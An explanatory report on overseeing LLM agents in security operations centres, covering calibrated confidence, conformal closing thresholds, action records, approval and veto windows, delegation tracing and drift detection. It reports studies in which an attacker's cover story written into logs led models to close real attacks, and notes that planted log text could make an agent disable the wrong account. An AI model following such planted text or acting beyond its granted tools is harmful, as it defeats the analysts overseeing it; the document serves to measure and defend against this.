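In the triage experiment, Canale's two Gemini models closed an alert if they answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7. With this fixed threshold, one model lost 17 of the 39 detected attacks and the other lost 12. Without the models, analysts would have received 32.7 false alarms a day over a day and a half of simulated activity.

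Canale also tested flash-lite, the smaller model, behind a policy gate. The gate let flash-lite close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier stages had given the alert a risk score below 0.9.

| | False alarms a day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Flash-lite, closing at 0.7 | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with the gate | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
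| Gemini 4, closing at 0.7 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks. A SOC manager would notice the drop in false alarms at once, but probably not the missing attacks.

The gate caught six more attacks at little cost. It added 4.6 false alarms a day, or about seven over the whole period, and reviewing those seven at $20 each would cost $140. But flash-lite still closed 17 alerts that showed attacks, and its confidence score must have been at least 0.9 on each. The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from the confidence condition, because the gate applied the risk limit at the same time. This was one simulated run with far more attacks than a real organisation would see, so the balance between attacks caught and false alarms added would differ elsewhere.

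For the fine-tuned models that always stated 0.9, every answer passed the confidence condition, so only the risk limit could still hold an alert back. A SOC can find this fault quickly by plotting the scores from a week of alerts, but a reviewer who reads one record at a time would see a plausible 0.9 and not suspect a problem. Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the calibrated probability of its verdict, but does not test this. Canale's later experiments relied more on a policy that specifies which alerts the model may close.

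### Confident misses on unfamiliar attacks

A SOC can calibrate a score only on attacks it already knows about. To test what happens with unknown attacks, Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to classify recorded web requests. They left one of seven attack families at a time out of the data used to train the model, calibrate it and set its thresholds. One of the families was path traversal, in which an attacker asks a web server for files outside the folder it is supposed to share.

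Over ten training runs, the model gave between 37% and 60% of the path-traversal attacks withheld from training a probability below 0.05. When allowed to escalate 5% of harmless traffic, it escalated 50% to 81% of those attacks, compared with 99.8% when the training data included path traversal. In all ten runs it still escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the families it was trained on, so an ordinary test using only those families would not have revealed the problem.

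A stricter closing rule would not have helped. The probabilities assume equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a probability of 0.05 falls to about 0.00005. That is well below the limit of 0.0004, so the cost rule would have closed these attacks with apparent good reason. Averaging the probabilities from all ten runs did not solve the problem either.

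The failure depends on the attack and the model. ModernBERT gave a probability below 0.05 to only 3% of withheld cross-site scripting attacks, which plant malicious code in web pages. Jev and Clef, which the researchers did not train on these data, escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family at the same 5% allowance. Their makers don't disclose the training data, which may include these public attacks. Jev escalated all nine attacks published after its release, but that is a small sample.

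The percentages are for single web requests, so they don't carry over to an agent running SOC investigations. The danger is greatest for models trained on labelled past attacks, as Canale's results on withheld attack types also suggest. A SOC that fine-tunes an agent on its own closed alerts should withhold some attack types from both tuning and calibration, then count how many alerts of those types the agent closes with high confidence.

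### Thresholds with a guarantee

Selective prediction means letting a model decide only when it is confident enough and passing on the rest. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of cases that the model decides, and selective risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. Laya was right in 80.0% of its decisions when it decided 90% of Nandakishore's cases, and in 97.6% when it decided only the 25% it was most confident about.

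A threshold chosen from past cases can let through more errors on new ones. Nandakishore picked the lowest threshold that kept errors to 10% or less on 1,000 past decisions. The error rate was 9.2% on those decisions and 14.0% on 1,000 new ones, partly because Nandakishore had also used the past decisions for calibration. Of the 177 security decisions that passed the threshold, 26 were wrong, including one with a confidence of 1.0.

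Conformal methods choose the threshold so that a guarantee comes with it. One version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* past attacks and have the model give each a score for how likely it is to be an attack.
2. Choose the share of attacks, α, that the SOC is willing to close.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k*, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down.
4. Close new alerts only if their scores are below that value.

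With 199 past attacks and α = 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new attack is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10/200, or 5%. This limit holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, but a poor model causes many more false alarms.

All of this assumes that new attacks resemble old ones closely enough to be "exchangeable", meaning that nobody could tell from the scores which attacks came first. New kinds of attack break that assumption. Kisielewicz and colleagues set a conformal rule to close at most 5% of attacks. With ModernBERT, the rule closed 1.2% of attacks from known families. It closed 65% of path-traversal attacks when that family was withheld, and 43% of attacks using Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in widely used logging software.

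Attackers can also disguise a known attack. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) found that a threshold set on ordinary network traffic lost its guarantee when someone altered the features an attacker controls. A standard correction for changing data, which gives some past cases more weight, did not restore the guarantee. Removing those features and others calculated from them made the model immune to the alterations tested, but reduced its accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points.

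A related method, Learn Then Test, controls the quantity that matters most for closures, which is the share of closed alerts that are attacks. For each possible threshold, the SOC counts the alerts *N* in a labelled sample that it would close and the attacks *K* among them. It then calculates how likely it would be to find *K* attacks or fewer if the true share were at the limit α:

Σ C(*N*, *i*) α^*i* (1 − α)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *K*.

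If this probability is small enough, the threshold passes, and the SOC tests the next, less cautious threshold, stopping when one fails. Messoudi and Mansar compared this method, Learn Then Test, with simpler ways to choose a threshold, on tasks such as moderating content and detecting malicious instructions to a model. The simpler methods exceeded the target error in about half of the settings, while Learn Then Test did so in 7.8%. The targets ranged from 5% to 50%, and none of the data were SOC alerts.

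A target of 0.0004 requires a much larger sample. Even if the sample contains no attacks, (1 − 0.0004)^*N* must fall below 0.05, so the SOC needs about 7,500 closed alerts that someone has checked. Checking them at $20 each costs $150,000. One attack in the sample raises the number to about 11,900. Few SOCs will ever check that many unfamiliar sign-ins, so for most types of alert they can't prove that any confidence score is high enough to justify closing an alert. The decision has to rest mainly on the evidence, such as a log that shows who registered the phone.

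### What to display beside the score

A score can still help an analyst decide which alerts to open first, provided that she can see what it is worth. For the finance sign-in, the screen could replace "benign, 0.92" with the following, which uses invented results:

| Item | For the sign-in |
|---|---|
| Source | Written by the model, not calibrated |
| Past cases | 140 unfamiliar sign-ins that agent 2.3 called benign at 0.90 to 0.95, chosen at random and checked by analysts |
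| Outcome | 137 benign, 3 attacks |
| Likely share of attacks | 2.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 6.1% |
| Limit for closing | 0.04% |

The source of the score matters because a 0.92 written by a model and a 0.92 counted from repeated runs are different measurements. The past cases have to concern the same type of alert, since a good record on malware alerts is weak evidence of accuracy on sign-in alerts. They should also be a random sample of the agent's proposals to close alerts. If analysts had checked only the alerts that looked odd, the measured share of attacks would probably be too high, and if they had counted every unchecked closure as benign, it would be too low.

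The record's reliability depends on the number of cases. Three attacks in 140 cases leave a wide interval, but even its lower end is ten times the limit. With only 12 past cases and no attacks, the interval would run from zero to about 26%, and the screen should show "too few cases to judge" instead of "100% correct". The same applies after the model or its instructions change, because the old cases describe how the agent behaved before the change.

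## Recording and limiting what the agent does on its own

A confidence score rarely proves that an agent can safely close an alert, so a SOC also has to record what the agent does and limit what it may do on its own. The limits should depend on how easily someone could undo a mistake.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Reopen it | The time the attacker gained, and any logs that have expired |
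| Change a detection rule | Restore the old version and run it over stored logs | Alerts from any period whose logs have expired |
| Revoke a session | The user signs in again | A few minutes, perhaps unsaved work |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it to the network | Whatever the machine should have done meanwhile |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | Missed deadlines, such as a payment run |
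| Delete data | Restore a copy, if one exists | Everything, including evidence, if none does |

A SOC should treat closing an alert as an action, with its own limits and records, even if the vendor describes the agent as "read-only". Closing looks like the mildest of these actions because it changes nothing on the network, but it is also the most frequent. The selective agent in the earlier example closed 940 of 1,000 alerts, which would mean 9,400 closures a day in a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day. A wrong closure may also go unnoticed by everyone except the attacker, whereas an employee whose account stops working phones the help desk within minutes.

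Changing a detection rule can have the same effect as closing alerts in advance. If the agent adds an exception for sign-ins from newly registered phones, the SIEM will not raise an alert when an attacker registers a phone and signs in from it, so there will be no investigation and no trace to review. Someone can restore the old rule with one click, but only after noticing that alerts are missing.

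The target of an action matters as much as the action itself. Isolating a laptop interrupts one person's work, but isolating a payment server may stop the whole business. The policy gate should therefore list the accounts and machines the agent may touch as well as the commands it may run.

### The action record

Suppose that someone renews the agent's expired credential at 09:10 and the agent repeats its fourth search. The identity-check log now shows that whoever registered the phone used a code sent to a telephone number that someone had added to the account ten minutes earlier. The agent changes its verdict to malicious and proposes to end all of the account's sessions. The record of that action, again with invented details, could look like this:

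| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposal | End all sessions of the finance account, 09:13 |
| Rule that allowed it | Response policy 9, rule 4: the agent may end the sessions of an ordinary user after a suspicious identity check |
| Authority | The SOC manager, who approved policy 9 on 12 January |
| Identity used | Agent 2.3, through the service account `soc-response` |
| Evidence at that moment | All search results so far, with the coverage statement |
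| Exact command | The full request, including the account's ID |
| State before | Account enabled, three active sessions |
| Confirmed result | Request accepted at 09:14; no sessions listed at 09:16; the mail app's existing access expires at 10:05 |
| Reversal | The employee signs in again after the help desk confirms who is calling |
| People told | Duty analyst at 09:14, the employee by phone at 09:20 |

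The result has to come from the system the agent acted on. "Request accepted" shows only that the identity system received the request. Some applications keep working for a while with access they obtained earlier, so here the thief could read mail until 10:05. An analyst who saw only "sessions revoked" would think the thief had already lost access.

The state before the action matters because a reversal should restore it. If the personnel department has already disabled a former employee's account and the agent disables it again, an automatic "undo" that enables the account would let the former employee back in.

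The software should save the proposal, rule, evidence and command before it acts, and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, a reviewer can see the unfinished entry and check what happened. If it can't save the entry, it shouldn't send the command. AgentTrace, the recorder described earlier, lets the agent continue when logging fails, which may be tolerable when the agent is running a search but is a poor choice when it is changing someone's account.

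When the agent closes an alert, the record needs the same fields. Its reversal entry should also give the date the relevant logs expire, because reopening the alert after that date will achieve little.

### Why a service account cannot identify who acted

The identity system's audit log would show that the `soc-response` account ended three sessions at 09:14. If the agent handles dozens of alerts at once under that account, the entry wouldn't show which investigation led to the command, which rule allowed it, or whether an analyst approved it.

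Investigators often try to fill this gap by matching entries that are close in time. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026), a paper from Splunk and its parent company, Cisco, shows why this can fail. In one example, a log contains five events by the same user and agent: three in a document tool and two in Slack. The log is consistent with one task if the events are grouped by time, two if they are grouped by tool, and five if they are grouped by trace.

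The general proof is that a log with no information about delegations looks the same whichever delegation each event belongs to, so no analysis of the log can always identify the right one. (A second example in the paper fails because its two supposedly different groupings contain the same events, but the proof doesn't depend on it.) The result is close to the obvious point that unrecorded information can't be recovered, but it gives a SOC reason not to expect a better correlation tool to solve the problem.

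A trace identifier is enough if the agent handles each alert in a single trace from start to finish. It stops being enough when the agent passes work to another agent, tries again an hour later, or waits for an approval that starts a new trace. Mishra and Sharad therefore send tool calls through a gateway that creates an identifier for each delegation, ties it to an authenticated person or service, and adds it to every call. When one agent hands work to another, the new delegation has its own identifier and a link to its parent. For the sign-in, the links could be:

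```
D1  SOC manager -> triage agent      investigate sign-ins under policy 9
└── D2  triage agent                 the alert of 3 March
    └── D3  response agent           end the account's sessions
```

A search for D2 and everything below it returns both the investigation and the command, even if the two agents ran on different machines. The gateway also translates each tool's commands into common verbs such as "read", "write" and "revoke", so one search covers every tool. It marks a call without a delegation as "unbound", which keeps a gap in the records from looking like a normal event. The agents can't choose their own identifiers, because a compromised agent could then blame its actions on someone else.

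The format requires every event to name a human user. That suits an assistant working for an employee, but a SOC agent may investigate an overnight alert without anyone asking it to. The SOC could name the person who approved the policy as the user, and create a new delegation whenever an analyst approves a particular action.

### How well the usual methods attribute actions

Mishra and Sharad measured how badly the usual methods do on simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They ran three kinds of task 3,000 times each. An agent read from several tools in parallel in the first, started helper agents in the second, and failed and tried again in the third. Between 60% and 80% of the events had a trace identifier.

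Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events in the parallel task and 4% in the task with retries. It recovered all of them in the task with helpers, because each delegation there happened to produce one connected trace.

Grouping by time recovered 100% at the median in every task, but this is less impressive than it sounds. A method that put everyone's events into one group would also score 100%, and the paper doesn't measure how many unrelated events the groups contained. It does count how many different groupings fit the same log. For grouping by time in the task with helpers, the median was 10,856. (The paper's text attributes that number to grouping by trace, which conflicts with its own results table.)

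The gateway both supplied the identifiers and recorded the correct answers, so its perfect scores in this test are not evidence that it works. The overhead measurements from a small trial with real tool calls are more useful: the extra fields added 247 bytes to each event, and the gateway took at most 0.29 milliseconds for 95% of calls. That delay would be negligible beside a SIEM search, but it might be larger on a busy system, and neither test involved a SOC.

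Like any gateway, this one misses calls that bypass it. It records whose authority the agent acted under, but not why the agent acted. If text planted in a log causes the agent to disable the wrong account, the action still appears under the SOC manager's delegation.

### Approval, a veto window or later review

A SOC can make the agent wait for approval, let it act unless someone objects within a set time, or let it act at once and review the action later. Canale compared human review of every alert with immediate automatic action, using the triage model's verdicts in a simulation with 73 attacks. In the automatic version, the software isolated the person, device or service if the verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was "benign", and sent all other alerts for human review.

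| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic isolations a day | 0 | 16 |
| Isolations of harmless users or systems a day | not reported | 2 |

Automatic action was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the model may have acted on the easier cases. The comparison may also overstate the human reviewers' performance, since Canale describes a delay for them but no error rate. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced isolations to 14 a day, of which 1.3, or about one in eleven, still hit a harmless target.

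One kind of mistake in the simulation was isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. In a real SOC, the action record would need to show whether the model had received the on-call schedule. If it hadn't, someone has to repair the data feed. Otherwise, the fault lies in the model or in the rule that let it act.

**Approval before the action** requires the reviewer to see the evidence, the gaps in it, the exact command and what the command will interrupt. It fails when a fast response is needed, because the attacker keeps working while the request waits. It also fails when there are many requests. If each of the 76 daily reviews took 75 minutes, the average in the Prophet Security survey, they would fill the shifts of about twelve analysts. People with long queues also tend to approve requests without reading them.

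An approval can also go out of date. If an analyst agrees at 09:14 to isolate a laptop and the command runs at 11:00, someone may by then be using the laptop to give a presentation to a customer. The software should tie each approval to one command and one target, let it expire after a few minutes, and ask for approval again if the agent changes anything.

**A veto window** lets the agent announce an action and carry it out after, say, ten minutes unless someone stops it. The reviewer needs the same information as for an approval, plus the time left and what will happen if nobody replies. In the simulation, the median time to contain was about 20 minutes longer with human review. If people take that long to respond, most ten-minute windows would expire before anyone looked, giving the attacker ten more minutes with little added scrutiny from the SOC. When a window expires, the record should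 read "no objection received", never "approved".

**Later review** suits actions that are urgent and easy to reverse, such as ending a session. The reviewer needs the confirmed result, any side effects and a working way to undo the action. Later review doesn't help when the agent has deleted data that has no backup. It is also difficult for closures because there are so many. Reviewing 5% of 9,400 daily closures at five minutes each would take 39 hours of staff time a day. If the agent wrongly closed 20 attacks a day, as the selective agent would at that volume, a random 5% sample would contain one of them on average.

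For the finance account, the agent could reasonably end the sessions at once, because a mistake would delay the employee by a few minutes. Disabling the account should need an analyst's approval during working hours, when she can phone the employee. At night, a short veto window may be less risky, since a thief could do more damage before morning than a locked account would. The agent should never delete suspicious mail without approval, but it could move the mail to a protected folder to keep the evidence.

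### A policy that limits what the model may close

Human review of a few closures can't prevent most wrong ones, so the SOC has to restrict which alerts the model may close in the first place. Canale tested this in a complete pipeline, which processes an alert in four steps:

1. Rare and severe signs of attack, such as a program breaking out of its container, go straight to analysts.
2. Software combines the other signs into a risk score for each person, device and service, and passes part of the risk on to those connected with them.
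3. A fixed policy sends every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more to analysts without asking the model.
4. Gemini 4 judges the rest. It can close an alert only by answering "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Three simulated two-day periods contained 209 attacks, and the first two steps detected 127 of them. Of those, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on the verdict, and Gemini 4 left at least one alert for each in the analysts' queue. It also reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

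The policy's main benefit is that it caps the damage. Even a model that closed everything it was allowed to close could have lost at most 25 of the 127 detected attacks. Canale tried other models in the same position, including the small fine-tuned model that always states a confidence of 0.9:

| Model | Attacks lost, of 25 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
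| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, one round of training | 15 | 2.2 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Small model, two rounds of training | 0 | 10.2 |

A SOC that chose the model with the fewest false alarms would have picked the one that missed the most attacks.

Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks, but with so few, even a true loss rate of 11% would produce no losses about one time in twenty. On three new simulated periods, created after the design was final, the model lost 4 of the 128 detected attacks. Two of the four were of types that Canale had not used to tune the detection rules.

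In the first three periods, Gemini 4 also wrongly closed 109 of the 395 alerts it judged that contained evidence of an attack. No attack was missed entirely, because each one had raised another alert that stayed open. A SOC may not have this protection, because many SOCs merge related alerts into one incident to save analysts' time, and a model that closes the incident closes every alert in it. The record of a closure should therefore list the other open alerts about the same person or machine, and the policy could forbid the model from closing the last one.

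Running the policy before the model produced the same decisions as applying the limits afterwards, and took only 482 model calls instead of 596. Without the limits, Gemini 4 would have lost four attacks in the first three periods. Better input mattered more than the limits. In one of those periods, Gemini 4 kept 67% of all attacks in the queue when its alerts came from the connected risk scores and 37% when they came from a simpler scoring method, with the same number of false alarms.

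Limiting the agent's ability to close alerts can't help with attacks that never raise one. The pipeline missed 82 of the 209 attacks before the model was involved. It detected 113 of the 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of the 81 attacks of other types. An auditor who looked only at the agent's records would find no sign of the 82 missed attacks.

Automatic action can also help an attacker test the agent. Canale let a simulated attacker write a cover story into the logs, see the verdict and try again. Within eight attempts, this got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had previously kept open, or 30% when the limits on risk and confidence applied. A real attacker can't read the verdict, but can often guess it from whether a stolen session still works. In a test against the complete pipeline, four attempts to hide each of seven attacks all failed, again because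 other alerts remained. Most attempts in the earlier test made the model rate the activity as more suspicious, so a SOC that links repeated attempts has a good chance of noticing them.

### Agents that write detection rules

Some SOCs are going further and letting agents change the detection rules. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, describes a platform in *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) that Orange Innovation, part of the telecoms company Orange, was still developing and rolling out in June. A monitoring tool called Falco uses eBPF to watch every request that selected programs make to the operating system. A statistical model filters these events, and language-model agents handle the rest. One aim is for the agents to take over writing detection rules from analysts.

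InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes what is probably the same platform, running in the core of a telecoms company's 5G network. It claims that the system cut the average times to detect and respond by 40%, and human work to a twelfth of what it was. These figures appear to be the builders' own, and they don't measure how often an agent writes a bad rule.

Analysts will quickly notice a rule that is too broad, because it floods them with alerts, but they are much less likely to notice one that is too narrow. Before a changed rule goes live, software can run the old and new versions over the past month's logs and list every alert that would disappear. The action record should include that list, both versions of the rule, the agent's reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it.

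The statistical filter needs checking too, because events it discards never reach an agent, so they never appear in an investigation record. Orange's filter is an Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual combinations of measurements. In Canale's simulation, a detector of this type found only 36% of attacks on its own. Orange's data and settings differ, so its filter may do much better, but the SOC can find out only if it keeps and examines a sample of the discarded events.

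A SOC can also restrict an agent by limiting the tools it can reach. Berroubache, who manages 5G-core security monitoring at Orange, describes this approach in a conference talk on setting limits at the boundaries of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. If the triage agent can connect only to a server with search tools, it can't disable an account or edit a rule, whatever an attacker writes in the logs. A reviewer can check this limit by reading the list of tools. The investigation record should keep that list for every run, because an engineer may later give the search server a tool that can change accounts.

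## Detecting when the agent's behaviour changes

An agent that handles alerts about unfamiliar sign-ins well in March may close too many of them by September. Engineers call this drift, which means that the agent, its data or the attacks have changed in a way that makes its decisions better or worse. Drift can happen overnight or over months, even if the SOC did nothing to cause it.

### Where drift comes from

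| Cause | Example for the sign-in agent | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider moves a model name to a newer model | The model name in each reply |
| Edited instructions or tool | An engineer shortens search results to save tokens | Instruction and tool versions |
| Changed log format | An upgrade renames a field that a search filters on | Searches that used to return records come back empty |
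| Changed organisation | The company opens an office in Lisbon | The mix of alerts |
| New attacks | Thieves start registering their own phones before they sign in | Reviewed closures and incidents, perhaps nowhere else |
| The agent's own past verdicts | The agent looks up a closure from February and treats it as proof | Past cases among its citations |

Version fields show when the model, instructions or tools changed. Changes in the outside world have no version number, so the SOC has to look for their effects on the agent's behaviour.

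*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviour becomes more or less common, from concept drift, in which the behaviour itself changes. The Lisbon office causes data drift, because the SIEM suddenly raises more alerts of a known kind. Thieves who register their own phones cause concept drift, because a registered phone is no longer good evidence of an innocent employee. Concept drift is harder to notice because decisions can become wrong while the incoming data look the same.

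Harmless changes can also cause false positives. When Canale simulated a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, false positives rose from 317 to 393 a day for a detector that flags anything new for a person or machine, but only from 30 to 35 for a method that combines several weak signs before it raises an alert.

Feedback from past verdicts can reinforce an agent's mistakes while appearing to improve it. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a hypothetical triage agent that takes a flaw's lack of internet exposure into account 80% of the time and ignores it the other 20%. The paper suggests fine-tuning the model on its own answers to make it more consistent. If an agent wrongly closes alerts for a type of attack 80% of the time, training it on those verdicts could push the figure towards 100%. The SOC should mark which past verdicts a person has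 checked, and use only those for training or as evidence in later cases.

### Measuring run-to-run variation first

An unchanged agent can give different verdicts on the same alert. A SOC that hasn't measured this variation can't tell whether a changed verdict means drift. Engineers can measure it by running the same version several times on a few hundred past alerts, with the logs frozen, and counting the alerts on which the verdicts differ.

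*Agentic Security* (2026), which covers agents that look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, explains why turning down a model's randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent makes *L* random choices, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way in two runs. The chance that both runs make all the same choices is then at most

κ^*L*.

With κ = 0.99 and 50 choices, this is 61%. Different choices often lead to the same verdict, so the formula doesn't predict how often verdicts change, but it does show why removing choices helps more than making each one slightly more predictable. Engineers can remove choices by using fixed rules for sorting the input and limiting the number of steps.

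Stable average scores can hide changes in individual verdicts. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested programs that scan add-on packages for AI agents ("skills") for malicious content, running each program three times on the same data. In 23 of 28 settings, the standard deviation of the F1 score was no more than 0.02. Yet two of the scanners changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the skills in one collection, with errors in one run roughly replacing errors in another.

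Verdicts that rest on little evidence seem to vary most. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tested an agent that looks for security bugs in code by running it ten times on identical input. Of the findings supported by several of the agent's judgements, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those supported by only one. Triage may be steadier. One repeat of Canale's triage stage reproduced every verdict, but on another occasion Gemini 4 closed an alert it had kept open in an earlier run.

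If repeated runs of the old version disagree on 4% of alerts, an update that also changes 4% of verdicts is not by itself a sign of drift. The direction of the changes still matters, because random changes should not mostly be towards closing alerts.

### Sampling the alerts that nobody sees

The hardest drift to detect is an increase in missed attacks, because people rarely label closed alerts. If the agent starts closing more alerts about real attacks, analysts receive fewer alerts and may see fewer false alarms. A manager could easily report the shorter queue as a success. The misses stay hidden unless a later alert or incident exposes them.

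The remedy is to have analysts review a random sample of closed alerts. If a share *q* of closed alerts are attacks, the chance that *n* reviews include at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 0.7% of closed alerts are attacks, 100 reviews have about a 50% chance of including one. A 95% chance takes 427 reviews.

Even if reviewers find no missed attacks in a sample of *n* closed alerts, the true rate of missed attacks could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 reviews, that upper limit is 1%. In a SOC whose agent closes 9,400 alerts a day, a 1% rate would mean 94 missed attacks a day.

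Detecting a change in the rate takes far more work. A SOC needs about 3,300 reviews before the change and 3,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of attacks has doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%, at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per review, that is 275 hours for each period. Random review is therefore a slow way to detect drift. It is more useful for putting an upper bound on the miss rate and for finding individual misses, because analysts can use one missed attack to search for similar closures.

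The reviewer has to run fresh searches before the logs expire. If she only reads the agent's record, she will miss whatever the agent missed.

A simple random sample will contain few alerts of rare, severe types. Suppose that the agent closes 10,000 alerts, 200 of them about administrators' accounts, and that 4 of those 200 are attacks. A random sample of 300 has only an 11% chance of including any of the four. Stratified sampling divides the alerts into groups and samples each at its own rate. If analysts review 100 of the administrator alerts and 200 of the rest, the chance rises to 94%. The drawback is a higher upper limit on the miss rate among ordinary alerts. If the reviews find no missed attacks, that limit is about 1.5% with 200 reviews, instead of 1% with 300.

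The overall rate must then weight each group by its real size. If the reviewers find two attacks among the 100 administrator alerts and none among the other 200, the estimate is

0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.04%.

Dividing two attacks by 300 reviews would give 0.67%, nearly 17 times too high.

Samples that analysts collect to train a model are a poor way to measure how often it misses attacks. *STRAL* (Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates an alert filter with newly labelled alerts. Half of those alerts come from near the filter's threshold and half from the highest scores. Attacks that the filter scores very low would rarely be in either group, so the labels can't show how often it misses them.

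### What the routine signals can show

The investigation records provide faster signals than sampling. In another invented example, an upgrade in August renames a field in the identity-check log. The agent's search for how someone registered a new phone still runs without an error, but it always returns no results.

| Signal for unfamiliar sign-ins | First week of March | First week of September |
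|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed | 352 of 400 (88%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Escalations that analysts overrode | 24 of 48 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Average confidence | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Searches that returned nothing | 21% | 38% |
| Searches per verdict | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Sign-ins from new devices | 31% | 30% |

The closing rate has risen by seven percentage points, much more than chance would explain. Either fewer attacks or a more careless agent could have caused the rise. The SOC also has to calculate the rate for each type of alert, because closing 28 more sign-in alerts in a week of 70,000 alerts would raise the overall rate by only 0.04 points, too little for anyone to notice.

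A fall in the override rate is weak evidence that the agent has improved. Analysts mostly override escalations, because those are the alerts they see, so the rate is almost no help in detecting alerts that the agent wrongly closed. It also depends on how willing analysts are to disagree with the agent.

The agent's average confidence has barely moved. That doesn't show that its verdicts are still sound, since a model can be just as confident with less evidence. A sudden shift in confidence often points to a new model or new instructions.

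The fault here shows up as empty searches. These matter because Tsegai and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to close an attack when their searches returned no records. Splitting the empty-search rate by log source makes the fault obvious, because the rate for the identity-check search has risen from 30% to 100%. The rate alone can't show whether the query is broken or the log is quiet, but an engineer can find out by searching for a record she knows exists.

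**Searches per verdict** are unchanged, because the agent still makes the same requests. A drop would suggest that a new model stops investigating sooner, and a rise might mean that it is repeating searches. Neither change would show whether the verdicts had improved.

**The input distribution**, here the share of sign-ins from new devices, is also steady. It would have shown the opening of the Lisbon office, but it can't show a broken search or a new meaning for an old pattern. Software can monitor such figures. Ndichu and colleagues use a method called ADWIN, which compares recent values with older ones and raises an alarm if their averages differ by more than chance would explain. They apply it to the filter's scores and stress that an alarm shows only that the scores have changed. Updating the filter can set off the next alarm.

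A model can also keep ranking cases well after its threshold stops working. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of Windows files and tested it on files from the next eleven. In every month, a random malicious file scored higher than a random harmless one at least 99.86% of the time. But the threshold that should have flagged 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% in the worst month. Retraining the model every month brought that month's rate down to 0.03%, but also lowered the share of malware it caught from 98.6% to 95.9%. A SOC should therefore track both how well the scores rank cases and how many cross the threshold it uses.

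### Replaying known cases before a change

A SOC can catch some harmful updates before they go live by running the old and new versions of the agent on the same labelled cases. Stored results from past searches aren't enough, because the new version may run different searches. The SOC needs a copy of the logs that both versions can search, as in ALERT-BENCH, where Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded telemetry through a working SIEM.

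Suppose the replay set has 300 alerts. The old version gets 270 right and the new one 261. If these results came from two separate sets of 300 alerts, a difference of nine could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.25). But both versions judged the same alerts, so the SOC can count the alerts on which they differ. The new version is wrong on 12 that the old one got right, and right on 3 that the old one got wrong.

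The exact McNemar test asks how often a split this uneven would occur if each of these 15 cases were equally likely to go either way:

*p* = 2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] / 2^15 = 2 × 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035.

The test ignores the other 285 cases, as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains in its own example. The factor of 2 allows for a difference in either direction. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) omits this factor because it tests only for harm. Omitting it here would give 0.018. A SOC can also test only for harm if it decides to do so before seeing the results.

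Run-to-run variation doesn't bias the test, because random changes are equally likely in both directions, but it can make a real difference hard to detect. Running each version several times on every case reduces this problem.

The SOC should also count attacks separately. If the new version misses three severe attacks that the old one caught and catches no new ones, the test gives *p* = 0.25, but the SOC should still not install the update until it knows why those attacks were missed.

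An update can clearly improve overall recall and still miss many important alerts that the original version would have caught. In the largest data set that Ndichu and colleagues used for their main comparison, updating the filter raised recall from 36.11% to 40.29%. The updated filter caught 3,000 important alerts that the original would have missed, but missed 2,328 of the 5,805 that the original would have caught. False positives rose from 1,400 to 3,517. The paired test would show an improvement in recall, but the SOC would need a list of the lost cases to see which detections it had given up. The filter was a conventional classifier, and the data set's "important" alerts weren't all confirmed attacks, but an updated agent could also gain some detections while losing others.

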